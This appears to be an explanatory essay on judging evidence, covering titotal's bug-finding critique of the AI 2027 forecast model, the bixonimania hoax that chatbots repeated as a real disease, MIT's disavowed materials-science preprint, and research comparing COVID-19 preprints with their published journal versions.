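The costliest error that titotal exposed was in the speed-up from AI research. The model multiplies the pace of research by a factor that starts at 1.1, for the modest help that AI gave in early 2025, and reaches 8.5 in Lifland's median case when the superhuman coder arrives. A factor of 1 means no help from AI. If x is the share of the way covered, the code used

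1.1 × (8.5/1.1)^x

which is 3.06 at the halfway point. titotal ran the calculation backwards, a test that forecasters call a backcast, and got a factor of about 0.6 for 2022. Taken literally, AI tools would have been slowing research down, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that they sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%.

The forecasters had meant to apply the growth only to the part above 1:

1 + 0.1 × (7.5/0.1)^x

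This is 1.87 at the halfway point and never falls below 1. According to AI Futures Project, the correction alone moves the model's median back by nine months. The corrected superexponential curve also fits METR's past data much better, which weakens another of titotal's criticisms. The forecasters attribute the better fit partly to luck, because they had not run a backcast before publishing.

### Disputes about presentation

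titotal criticised the simulation for not using a published S-shaped curve that Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted to RE-Bench scores. The curve predicted that AI would saturate the benchmark in 2026. The simulation instead used each forecaster's own estimate of the date, and Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal at first also accused them of leaving these estimates out of the write-up, but they were in a table, and titotal has since added a correction and an apology to the post.

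The forecasters clarified the text but deny misrepresenting anything, since they had printed the estimates and a reason for adjusting them. They also reject titotal's alternative fit, in which scores level off at about 0.5, and they are right to do so. METR's reference solutions already score 1.0, and titotal did not believe the result either.

The other case is a graph of a steep curve running through METR's data, which the team put on its website and shared on social media. Alexander called it AI 2027's prediction. titotal found that the curve did not come from the model. According to its caption, each doubling gets 15% easier, while the model used 10%. The forecasters apologised and replaced the graph, and later found another bug in the code that drew it. They still think titotal overrates the mistake. The graph showed higher horizons for 2025 than a typical run of the model, so new test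 results would have looked even better against the model's actual curve.

The two sides still disagree about what such a model is useful for. titotal drew six curves that arguably fit METR's 11 data points, with arrival dates for the superhuman coder ranging from within a year to never. AI Futures Project agrees that many curves fit, but argues that a rough model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. That may well be true for people who build the model and know its weaknesses. But most of the website's visitors saw only the story and the charts, and until December 2025 the forecast had no prominent warning that it relied heavily on judgement.

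### What happened to the forecast

With Lifland's settings, all the corrections together moved the time-horizon model's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Nine months of the shift come from the bug described above, and most of the rest comes from another critic, Peter Johnson, and from the forecasters' own fixes, so an assistant should not credit titotal with all of it.

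Their personal views moved too. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives these medians for AGI, which it defines as an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | 2035 |

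Lifland attributes the move in July 2025 partly to the corrections of the model.

The trend then reversed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first estimated real progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for a fully automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). By August, the estimated pace had risen to 70–90% of the scenario's. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. They cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is advancing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

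The 2027 date therefore looks more plausible now than when titotal criticised the model. The new forecast rests on newer evidence, though, so it does not fix the 2025 model. In August 2026 AI Futures Project itself listed the dispute over superexponential growth among the "huge weaknesses" of the time-horizon method, and said that it now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. A user who asks whether titotal was right needs separate answers about the model and the date.

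### What an assistant could have checked in June 2025

The forecast had stronger credentials behind it than the critique. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, the team had a forecasting record, and they said that hundreds of people had reviewed the text, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The critic, titotal, wrote under a pseudonym, claimed to be a computational physicist, which readers could not verify, and admitted to not being an expert on AI. An assistant that ranked the two by reputation would have dismissed a critique that found a serious bug.

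The best reason to take the critique seriously was that readers could check it. An assistant can put t = 45 into the equation and see that the result is infinite, so that point doesn't depend on who titotal is. It could also have run the model, which has only about 300 lines of code, with a different starting horizon. titotal also shared the code for the critique's graphs.

Published code is weaker evidence if nobody has examined it closely. The forecast's code had been public since April, but the bug was still there in June. The blogger behind *The practical value of flawed models* had experimented with the simulation, thought the curve looked suspicious, and set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero, but had missed how strange the curve was.

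The forecasters' response was also informative. titotal had asked Lifland to check the draft for factual errors, and the post reported which changes Lifland had agreed to make. In their first comment, Lifland and Kokotajlo then confirmed several mistakes and awarded titotal 500 dollars. People rarely concede a false criticism of their own work, so a concession is strong evidence that the criticism is right. A denial is much weaker evidence that it is wrong, since authors also dispute sound criticisms. Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote in the same comment that they had not looked closely at the section on speed-ups, which covered the part of the model with the nine-month bug, and that the effect seemed reasonable to them.

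In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger thezvi praised titotal for sharing the code, doing the mathematics, letting the forecasters respond and warning readers about possible errors.

A pseudonym matters more where a claim rests on experience. For example, titotal doubts that year-long projects are only slightly harder than week-long ones. No equation can answer that question, and the post includes a warning not to rely on titotal's judgment, because titotal has never worked in an AI lab. A pseudonym also hides conflicts of interest. But someone who has used the same one for years has a public record of posts and corrections, which an assistant can read as it would a named author's.

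### What karma measures

titotal's post reached 286 karma on the EA Forum, a high score. On both forums, readers can vote a post up or down, either normally or strongly, and votes from users with more karma of their own count for more. The score is the sum of these weighted votes, so 286 points can come from far fewer than 286 people. LessWrong has a separate vote for agreement on comments, but a post gets only one score, which combines agreement with thanks for the effort and interest in the topic. The votes also stay when the text changes. Anyone who upvoted the critique before titotal corrected the false accusation about RE-Bench still counts towards the total.

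There seems to be no systematic comparison of LessWrong karma with later accuracy, but an experiment on another site suggests caution. In that study, published in Science in 2013, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor gave randomly chosen comments on a news site a single upvote as soon as they appeared. These comments ended up with scores about 25% higher on average. An assistant can use karma to find posts that regular users thought worth reading, but karma is weak evidence that a particular calculation is right.

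People mostly vote on LessWrong posts in the first few days, a weakness of karma that the site's annual review addresses. Each December since 2019, users have looked back at posts from the previous calendar year. They nominate posts by voting, review the nominated ones, then vote again on those with at least one review. Stronger votes use more of a voter's budget. The delay lets reviewers ask whether an idea held up and whether anyone used it. On this schedule, posts from 2025, including titotal's, are eligible for the review that begins in December 2026, when voters can take the forecasters' full reply into account.

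The written reviews are more useful to an assistant than the ranking, because they give reasons. But no editor assigns reviewers, so a post may get a single short review or none. The voters also come from the same community that upvoted the posts, and they reward lasting value to that community, which isn't the same as accuracy.

### Upvotes and referees

A doctoral student in AI safety argued on the EA Forum that comments and upvotes are no substitute for peer review. Commenters are often not experts, and they cannot stop a work from appearing, so authors can ignore them. When an argument ends unresolved six replies deep, the post stands and nobody reads the argument. The community also takes for granted claims that it has never convinced outsiders of. The student therefore advises officials and funders to rely on refereed work, and researchers to treat forum posts as leads. As an example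 of work the forum neglected, the student cites their own theorem about safe AI agents. It had passed review at a leading conference on AI theory, but the forum post about it got 22 upvotes and one comment.

AI 2027 supports part of this. titotal could not delay the forecast's publication, and the story had already reached a huge audience by the time the critique appeared. The full reply and the warning about judgement came six months later. A referee could have demanded equations and a backcast before publication.

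The case gives less support to the points about expertise and insularity. The critic was an outsider to AI who openly rejected the community's style of forecasting, yet the forum's users upvoted the post. The forecasters replied at the top level of the discussion, where every reader could see their response. A referee probably would not have found the bug, since few referees run an author's code.

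Others accept that forums need better reviewing but would rather pay for reviews on the forums than set up an alignment journal. In a discussion of such a journal, one commenter suggested that funders reward good reviews on LessWrong. A small example of this approach is the AI Futures Project's bounty for critics, which paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. Their corrections account for most of a shift of more than two years in the model's median.

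## Two preprints that were wrongly believed: bixonimania and the MIT materials study

Outsiders could find the faults in the AI 2027 model because the forecasters had published its code. People and chatbots also rely on many papers that come without code or data. In 2024, chatbots repeated claims about an eye condition called bixonimania, a hoax that researchers had spread through blog posts and two preprints. Later that year, leading economists praised a preprint on AI in materials research, but MIT has since said that it has no confidence in the data. Anyone who read the bixonimania papers to the end would have found an admission that they were fake, while the materials paper contained nothing of the kind.

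### An eye condition that does not exist

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, came up with the hoax while teaching. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explains that few of her students understood where language models get their information. She wanted an example she could follow from the first mention of a condition to a chatbot's answer. Her team invented a disorder in which blue light from screens turns the eyelids pink. They named it bixonimania, which should have made any doctor suspicious because "mania" is a psychiatric term. They also made up a university and several researchers, which Osmanovic Thunström expected would make the material look credible. The team asked physicians and patients how to keep the experiment from doing harm.

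| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 March 2024 | The team publishes a blog post about bixonimania on Medium |
| 13 April 2024 | Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini describe the condition as real |
| 26 April 2024 | The first preprint appears on the server Preprints.org |
| 6 May 2024 | The second preprint appears there |
| 27 November 2024 | A refereed article in the journal Cureus cites the second preprint |
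| 30 March 2026 | Cureus retracts the article |
| 7 April 2026 | Nature reports on the experiment |
| 10 April 2026 | Preprints.org withdraws the second preprint |

Preprints.org took ten days to approve the first paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), whose invented authors are Izgubljenovic, Tippet, Thurberg and Deep. It posted the second, *Bixonimania* (2024), two days after submission and left it up for almost two years. It withdrew the second paper three days after Nature's report, citing "fabricated and non-authentic content".

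### Where the warnings stood

The team planted warnings throughout both papers:

- The results section of *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* calls the model's 92% accuracy an impressive feat "as this entire paper is made up". Its conclusion mentions the condition's "fictional nature".
- The second paper describes its participants as "fifty made-up individuals", and its title announces a trial with "an r-BS design".
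- The first author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser".
- The money came from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, "for its work in advanced trickery", and from the University of Fellowship of the Ring.
- The first paper thanks a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of a lab on board the USS Enterprise.
- One entry in its reference list carries the label "Fictional Reference".

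The plainest statement of this kind appears only in the first paper's results section, and the second paper does not contain it. NDTV's *Researchers Invented A Fake Eye Condition* wrongly reports that the papers started with such statements. Neither abstract has a plain warning. An assistant given only the abstracts would have seen an accuracy figure, a prevalence of about 1 in 90,000 and some highly significant p-values.

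Even so, the abstracts contain mistakes that a model with some general knowledge could catch. Both give the wavelength of blue light as 500–700 nanometres, which runs from green to red. The second mentions people with Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z, but the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin by its reaction to sunlight, has six types numbered I to VI.

The second paper's abstract describes fifty participants divided into two groups, but a table lists fifty in each. The same table shows that the blue-light group began with a pigmentation score of 7 out of 10, compared with 4 in the control group. Random assignment would almost never produce such a large gap. A careful reader would have rejected the trial for these flaws even if the paper had contained no jokes.

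### What the chatbots answered

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* collects several chatbot answers from April 2024. Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. NDTV reports that the AI search tool Perplexity gave the prevalence as one in 90,000, the figure in the first preprint's abstract.

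Copilot and Gemini may have picked up bixonimania before the team submitted the first preprint on 15 April, although most accounts say chatbots did so within weeks of the preprints. Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn’t Exist* dates Copilot's answer to 13 April, and NDTV dates Gemini's to the same day. If that date is right, neither answer can have come from a preprint, and the likely source is the team's posts on Medium. Osmanovic Thunström had doubted that a few blog posts would be enough to make the word turn up at all.

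The speed also suggests that the error probably came from a live web search, since the answer drew on a post only four weeks old and developers need months to train and release a model. Osmanovic Thunström instead stresses training data, especially Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. If the answer did come from a search, the system found a page about the condition and summarised it without checking whether it was reliable, as a research assistant should.

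When users asked chatbots about bixonimania by name, the chatbots described it. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, they first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, then bixonimania after she had ruled these out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen. Asking about the condition by name presupposes that it exists, and in April 2024 a search for the name could return almost nothing except the team's own pages, because people who had never heard of the disease had no reason to write a rebuttal.

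These single answers show that the error could happen but not how often it did, because the reports do not state how many times anyone asked each chatbot. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* cites a more systematic test, a 2026 study in The Lancet Digital Health in which Omar and colleagues analysed 3.4 million prompts across 20 language models, using real hospital discharge notes, health myths from social media and 300 scenarios that clinicians had approved. The models' safeguards could not reliably distinguish false claims from true ones when the false claims were written in familiar clinical language, as the bixonimania abstracts are.

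Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* reports that ChatGPT told Nature in March 2026 that bixonimania was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", but treated the condition as real a few days later. OpenAI responded that its technology had become better at giving safe and accurate medical information. Google said that the early Gemini answers came from a previous model. Several chatbots have corrected their answers since Nature's report, but this is weak evidence that they judge sources better, because a search for the name now leads to articles about the hoax. A fair test would need a new invented disease.

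### The refereed article that cited the hoax

In November 2024, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study of 250 patients with periorbital melanosis (POM), a real condition in which the skin around the eyes darkens. Patients with severe darkening averaged 6.6 hours of screen time a day, compared with 3.1 hours for mild cases. In discussing this result, Banchhor et al. wrote that "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and that research on the mechanism was under way. Their only source was the second preprint, and the reference list gives its full title, including the "r-BS design".

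The article had passed peer review at Cureus. Reviewers focus on an article's own methods and results, and they rarely open every reference cited for a passing remark. An assistant that takes a background sentence from a peer-reviewed article should therefore trust that sentence only as much as it trusts the cited source.

Cureus retracted the article 16 months after publishing it, once Nature had asked about it. The *Retraction* (2026) states that the editors no longer had confidence in the work's accuracy or provenance because three references were irrelevant, including one to a fictitious disease. Banchhor and colleagues disagree with the decision. The journal did not say that the patient data were false, and nobody has publicly established how the reference to the fictitious disease got into the paper. Osmanovic Thunström suspects that researchers increasingly use AI tools to find references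 and do not read them. This is plausible but unproven in this case.

Osmanovic Thunström also believes that the article made chatbots more confident, since a refereed journal now mentioned the condition, but she does not compare their answers before and after it appeared. Even so, an assistant that counts sources could have been misled, because it would have found a refereed article that seemed to agree with two preprints, when all three traced back to the same team in Gothenburg.

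### A trial with more than 1,000 researchers

Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a second-year doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* on arXiv in November 2024. The preprint describes a randomised trial of an AI tool among more than 1,000 materials researchers at a large, unnamed American company. The Decoder reported that teams with the tool supposedly produced 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and came up with 17% more product innovations than teams without it. The tool also supposedly made the researchers less happy in their work.

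If the trial was real, it was valuable evidence, because economists rarely get to study AI in a working laboratory and random assignment would largely rule out that the better teams had chosen to use the tool. The results also looked coherent, since new materials should lead to patents and then, more slowly, to products.

Two of MIT's best-known economists praised the work. Daron Acemoglu, who had just won a Nobel prize, called it "fantastic", and David Autor said he was floored. Toner-Rodgers acknowledged both in a footnote. The Wall Street Journal, Nature and The Atlantic covered the findings, according to Futurism. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* records that the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service also cited the preprint. Toner-Rodgers had meanwhile submitted it to The Quarterly Journal of Economics, one of the field's leading journals.

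In January 2025, a computer scientist with experience in materials science took concerns about the paper to Acemoglu and Autor, according to TechCrunch's *MIT disavows doctoral student paper on AI’s productivity benefits*. The two economists informed MIT, which began a confidential review in early February. The public heard nothing until 16 May, so for about four months an assistant searching the web could not have found these serious concerns.

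### What MIT said about the data

MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) quotes a letter to arXiv in which the university's disciplinary committee said that MIT does not trust the origin, reliability or validity of the data and has "no confidence in the veracity of ...". Acemoglu and Autor repeated this judgement in their own statement and added that nobody should rely on the findings in academic or public discussions.

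MIT said that Toner-Rodgers was no longer at the university and that it wanted to reduce "the effects of misconduct". It did not say what the misconduct was, that Toner-Rodgers had invented the data, or that the trial never took place. Privacy law and its own rules prevented it from disclosing the outcome of the review. Some commentators have called the case fraud, but an assistant that writes "MIT found that the data were fabricated" is attributing to the university a finding that it has not published. The 44% figure should not be used either way, but the distinction is important for describing a named person fairly.

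MIT also asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn. MIT understood that only authors could request a withdrawal and had told Toner-Rodgers to do so, but by 16 May he had not. A preprint's page can therefore look normal while the author's university is telling people to ignore the paper. An assistant should search for the title elsewhere before using a striking result. It should do this for journal articles too, because chatbots also cite retracted ones.

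### Checks an assistant can make

A rule against citing preprints would have kept both papers out of an assistant's answers. It would also have kept out the research on emergent misalignment for months, and it would have let the Cureus article through. Checks on the papers themselves do better, although they would have worked very differently in the two cases:

| Check | Bixonimania | Materials study |
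|---|---|---|
| Read the whole text | Reveals the hoax | Contains no admission; most readers suspected nothing |
| Look up the institution and the authors | They do not exist | They existed |
| Look for independent reports | Later mentions lead back to the hoax | Press and policy reports lead back to the preprint |
| Inspect the data | None available | None public |

Reading the whole text is the easiest check, and it would have been enough to discredit the bixonimania preprint. The assistant has to read the results, funding statement and acknowledgements as well as the abstract. If a tool gives it only the abstract, the assistant should not describe the study as though it had read the full text.

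Searching for an author's institution takes seconds. The hoax papers place theirs in Nova City, California, but neither the university nor the city exists, and its name appears as both Asteria and Austeria Horizon University. An honest author has almost no reason to make up an employer, so a non-existent university is very strong evidence against a paper. A missing publication record is much weaker evidence, because every researcher starts without one and some good critics, such as titotal, use a pseudonym.

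The same search would have made the materials paper look more trustworthy than it was. MIT was real, Toner-Rodgers was a student there, and the two professors had praised the work. But an affiliation only establishes where an author works. Someone who assumes the data are genuine will praise a well-written manuscript whether or not they are, so such praise has a likelihood ratio close to 1 on whether the data are sound. It would count for much more if the person had seen the original records or spoken to the company. The economists' later withdrawal of support is stronger evidence than their praise, just as the AI 2027 forecasters' concessions were stronger evidence than their denials.

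Independent reports are hard to recognise from a reference list alone. The second bixonimania paper cites three earlier articles with the condition's name in the title, supposedly from dermatology journals, and the first cites a case study from 2022. The team made up the condition, so none of these can be a genuine earlier study. An assistant that reads only the reference list will treat them as a small literature. It has to look up each article, then check whether anyone unconnected to the original authors has observed what was reported. For a disease, that means looking for case reports from other clinics or an entry in a medical classification.

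Independent confirmation of the materials study would have been a statement from the company or a similar trial elsewhere. Newspaper stories and policy papers about the preprint do not qualify. If each independent confirmation doubles the odds that a finding is true, five of them multiply the odds by 32, while five retellings of one preprint leave them unchanged. Repetition can still make a language model more likely to accept a claim, so an assistant should trace mentions to their origin before counting them.

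The last check is whether anyone else can inspect the data. An assistant can look for a public dataset, a plan registered before the trial, or the name of the organisation that took part. Patents are public, so outsiders could eventually have checked the claimed 39% increase if they had known the company's name. Economists often agree to keep a company anonymous in exchange for its data, so secrecy is not a sign of fraud. But here it meant that readers had to take one student's word that the data existed and were what the paper described. A public dataset could also have been fabricated, but specialists could at least have searched it for impossible values.

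An assistant can seldom do this last check itself, but it can tell the user that it hasn't been done. In December 2024 it could have written: "In an unrefereed preprint, an MIT doctoral student reports that an AI tool raised the number of new materials by 44% in a trial at an unnamed company. The data are not public, and no other study has confirmed the trial." In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the data or the research, and an assistant should now begin with that statement. It should also leave the 44% out of any estimate of how much AI helps science, including estimates it takes from reports that relied on the preprint.

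## COVID-19 preprints compared with their journal versions

Bixonimania and the MIT study are only two cases, too few to show how often preprints go wrong. In the first four months of the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists posted more than 6,000 preprints about the disease, and journals later published many of them. Researchers who compared the preprints with their journal versions found that conclusions rarely changed, but they could only compare preprints that had reached a journal.

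### How much changed on the way to a journal

*Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared the abstracts of 184 life-science and medical preprints with those of the published articles. Four readers marked every change in meaning and graded its importance. They found a major change to a main conclusion in 17.2% of the abstracts about COVID-19 and 7.2% of the others. Only one of the 184 published abstracts contradicted its preprint version.

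The team also used software to measure how much the wording changed, but this was a poor guide to changes in meaning. Some abstracts had many edits but kept the same meaning, while others had few edits and a major change. An assistant comparing two versions therefore has to read both.

*Comparison of effect estimates between preprints and peer-reviewed journal articles* (Davidson, Evrenoglou and colleagues, 2024) examined 109 randomised drug trials from COVID-NMA, a living (continually updated) systematic review. For outcomes such as death within 28 days, it compared the patient numbers in each trial's first preprint with those in the journal article. Everything matched in 81 trials. The estimated treatment effect differed slightly in nine trials and the direction of the effect changed in one, but no trial's overall conclusion changed. Fourteen articles added an outcome and six omitted one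 that was in the preprint, so a reader who has only the article can miss a result.

Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19*, read both versions of 119 trials in full. They found substantial differences in 65 of them, or 55%. The main result differed in 33 trials, about half the time because the authors had changed their statistical method. These changes were usually tiny, and only two trials ended up with a different conclusion:

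- One preprint reported a benefit. Its authors withdrew it because of errors in the analysis and later published the trial as showing no benefit.
- Another preprint reported no benefit, but the article reported one after the authors changed the statistical method.

The first change is clearly a correction, but the second may not be, because authors who try another method after seeing the data can keep whichever method gives the result they hoped for.

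Both teams cite a 2022 review by Zeraatkar and colleagues, who compared 74 pairs of trial reports and found few important differences. But according to Davidson and colleagues, the earlier *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* (Oikonomidi, Boutron and colleagues, 2020) found significant changes in results and conclusions in 55% of 66 pairs. Much of the difference between such figures comes from what each team counted as a change. In Bai's data, 55% of trials changed but 2% changed their conclusion, so an assistant that quotes either number has to say what it refers to.

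Authors also describe their methods slightly more fully in journals. In *Comparing quality of reporting between preprints and peer-reviewed articles*, Carneiro, Queiroz and colleagues (2020) scored 56 pre-pandemic preprints and their journal versions against a checklist, with three evaluators for each paper. The average paper reported 67.6% of the relevant items as a preprint and 72.3% as an article, a gain of about one item. The score fell in 15 pairs. Conflict-of-interest statements improved most, and journals commonly require these before any referee reads the paper. Without that item, the gain shrinks from 4.7 to 3.3 percentage points. The gain was no larger in journals with a higher impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles.

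None of these comparisons isolates the effect of peer review. Some authors post a preprint after revising it for referees, and others later add patients to the study or take advice from colleagues. Agreement between two versions also does not show that they are right, since both may contain the same error.

### What matched pairs leave out

A study of matched pairs can only include preprints that have a journal version. If journals reject the worst preprints, the remaining ones look better than preprints in general. Suppose 300 of 1,000 preprints have a flaw serious enough to overturn the conclusion. Suppose also that journals accept 90% of the sound preprints and 20% of the flawed ones, and that referees correct half of the flawed ones that journals accept.

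| | Sound | Flawed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted as preprints | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Published in a journal | 630 | 60 | 690 |
| Published with a corrected conclusion | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Never published | 70 | 240 | 310 |

Researchers who compare the 690 pairs will find that 30 conclusions changed, or 4%. They might infer that 96% of preprints are reliable, when the true figure is 70%. Most of the error comes from the 240 flawed preprints that never reach a journal. Another 30 are published uncorrected, so both versions have the same wrong conclusion. Even if referees corrected every flaw in the papers they accepted, researchers would find only 60 changes in the 690 pairs, or 9%.

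Studies that compare preprints with their journal versions leave out unpublished preprints, and the share they leave out varies greatly. Brierley's team collected its sample when journals had published only 4.0% of the COVID-19 preprints posted by then, and it warns that these quickly published papers may not be typical. Bai's team started with 152 trial preprints from 2021 and followed all of them for at least nine months, by which time journals had published 119. The share of the 152 preprints with a conclusion that did not hold up would be 1% if the conclusions of all 33 unpublished trials were right, and 23% (35 preprints) if all 33 were wrong.

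Outside drug trials, the unpublished share is similar or larger. Within two years, journals had published 77% of the preprints posted on the medical server medRxiv in September 2020, according to *Comparison of Clinical Study Results Reported in medRxiv Preprints*. For the biology server bioRxiv, the published share is about two-thirds, according to the literature review *The academic impact of Open Science* (2025). Recent summaries often omit the unpublished share. For example, *Preprint policies across journals and publishers in ecology and evolutionary biology* (2025) reassures journals that main findings do not change substantially between preprints and "the corresponding final publications". That is true, but the comparison excludes preprints that no journal published.

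Bai's team rated each trial's risk of bias, meaning how far weaknesses in its design, conduct or reporting could have distorted the result. Low-risk trials reached a journal at three times the rate of high-risk ones, and trials with more than 1,000 participants at about twice the rate of those with 200 or fewer. Trials that found a benefit did not reach a journal at a clearly higher rate, so journals do not seem to have selected papers simply for positive results. In Carneiro's sample, the 19 preprints that stayed unpublished reported 61.1% of the checklist items, compared with 68.8% for those that journals later published. This gap is wider than the average gain between a preprint and its own article, which suggests that journals raise reporting quality more by selecting papers than by improving them. But Carneiro and colleagues do not know whether the 19 were ever submitted to a journal.

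Other evidence suggests a smaller difference. Davidson's team found that published and unpublished trials had broadly similar characteristics. Zeraatkar's team found no link between risk of bias and publication, though Bai and colleagues attribute this to a shorter follow-up and a smaller sample. Davidson's team also compared preprints with articles by other researchers, which doesn't require both versions of the same paper. CRESS, their Paris research centre, reports that across 37 meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials, estimates of how well treatments worked did not differ significantly between 44 preprints and 70 articles. This makes it less likely that preprints exaggerate greatly on average, but a sample of this size could easily miss a modest exaggeration.

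Both of Davidson's comparisons also leave out some of the worst failures, because COVID-NMA removes retracted trials from its database. Unpublished trials are probably somewhat weaker than published ones, but nobody has established how many of them reached a wrong conclusion.

### Dexamethasone, ivermectin and Surgisphere

Averages give little help with a single striking result, and three cases from the pandemic show how much can depend on one.

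RECOVERY, a large British trial, randomly assigned more than 6,400 hospital patients to usual care with or without dexamethasone, a cheap steroid. Its leaders announced the result on 16 June 2020, posted a preprint on 22 June and published in the New England Journal of Medicine on 17 July. In the preprint, 29.0% of patients on ventilators who received the drug died within 28 days, compared with 40.7% of those who did not. The journal version gave 29.3% and 41.4%. Bai and colleagues cite the preprint as one that changed standard care before journal publication. British authorities had approved the treatment on the day of the announcement. Doctors who waited for the journal version would have withheld an effective drug for a month.

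In November 2020 a team at Benha University in Egypt posted a preprint on the server Research Square, reporting that the antiparasitic drug ivermectin cut deaths from COVID-19 by about 90%. Several meta-analyses included the trial, and in some of them it accounted for much of the apparent benefit. Jack Lawrence, a medical student in London, obtained the trial's data file and found that it did not match the paper. According to the file, some patients had died before the trial began. Other researchers found blocks of patient records that seemed to be copies of one another. Research Square withdrew the preprint in July 2021.

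The third case is a peer-reviewed analysis that The Lancet published on 22 May 2020. It used records from 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals, supplied by a small American company called Surgisphere, and linked the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine to more deaths. Within days the World Health Organization paused the hydroxychloroquine part of its own trial. Readers noticed that the paper reported more deaths in Australia than the country had recorded. Three of the four authors retracted the paper on 4 June, after Surgisphere would not give independent auditors the full data. The same day, the New England Journal of Medicine retracted another paper based on the company's data.

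An assistant that trusted journals and ignored preprints would have been wrong about both dexamethasone and the Surgisphere paper. It could have done better by asking who else could confirm that the patients existed. RECOVERY had a public protocol and enrolled patients at well over a hundred National Health Service hospitals, so many people outside the central team knew the trial was real. The Lancet's referees had only Surgisphere's summary of its records, much as readers of the MIT preprint had only one student's account of an unnamed company.

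### Rules for including preprints

People who write systematic reviews had to decide what to do with hundreds of unrefereed trials. They mostly kept preprints in and added checks:

- **Search outside journals.** Cochrane, an international organisation that produces reviews of medical evidence, has a standard that calls it "highly desirable" to search grey literature, such as reports, theses and conference abstracts. The aim is to reduce publication bias, the distortion that arises when some results are less likely than others to be published. The standard does not name preprints, but the same reason applies to them.
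- **Count each study once and keep every version.** *A comparison of preprint search aggregators* (2026) treats a preprint and its article as two reports of one study, and advises reviewers to include both without favouring the refereed one.
- **Watch for updates.** COVID-NMA used a tool that alerted its researchers when authors revised a preprint or published it in a journal. Two people then extracted the new data independently.
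- **Apply the same checks to both.** COVID-NMA's researchers rated the risk of bias for preprints and articles alike, and searched the Retraction Watch database for retracted trials.

Running the analysis with and without preprints is also useful. Zeraatkar's team did this for 60 comparisons, and in 58 of them the conclusion about whether a treatment helped, harmed or made no important difference was the same. Leaving preprints out could still weaken the evidence. Six months after the first trial results on interleukin-6 receptor blockers, a type of anti-inflammatory drug, the journal articles alone gave only low-certainty evidence that the drugs reduced deaths. Including preprints raised the certainty to moderate. In other comparisons preprints lowered the certainty, for instance by adding results that conflicted with the articles.

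Cochrane is stricter about preprints of its own COVID-19 reviews, which carry a warning not to rely on them to guide clinical practice. The two positions are compatible because a reviewer checks a preprint's methods and weighs it alongside all the other trials, whereas a doctor or patient may read a single preprint and act on it. An AI research assistant often reviews evidence for someone who may act on it, so it can use the preprint but should pass on the warning.

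Checks by systematic reviewers also seem to work better than waiting for comments. In a doctoral thesis on COVID-19 trials, Davidson (2024) found that systematic reviewers identified easily fixable problems in most trials, while reviews posted after publication were poor at identifying key problems. Davidson proposes that systematic reviewers send their findings back to the trial authors.

### Which findings apply to AI research

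A comparison of AI preprints with their conference or journal versions would have the same selection problem as in any other field, because it would miss the papers that no venue accepted. The advice to keep every version also applies to AI papers. Nature's article on emergent misalignment, for example, left out the 6% figure from the preprint. Many authors replace their arXiv preprint after a conference accepts it, so the newest version may already contain changes that referees asked for. Brierley's and Davidson's teams avoided this problem by using the first version of each preprint, and an assistant can do the same.

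These percentages do not carry over to AI papers. By the time a medical team posts its results, the trial is over, so referees can only ask for a clearer account or a different analysis. AI researchers can often run a new experiment in days, as Betley's team did when a referee asked for more controls, so an AI paper may change more between versions. Trial organisers also often register their plans in advance, as they did for 76% of the trials in Davidson's sample, which makes the plans hard to change unnoticed. AI researchers seldom register their experiments, and they have no widely used equivalent of the standard tool for rating a trial's risk of bias. Journals also published COVID-19 papers unusually quickly, a median of 19 days after the preprint in Brierley's sample, compared with 101 days for papers on other topics.

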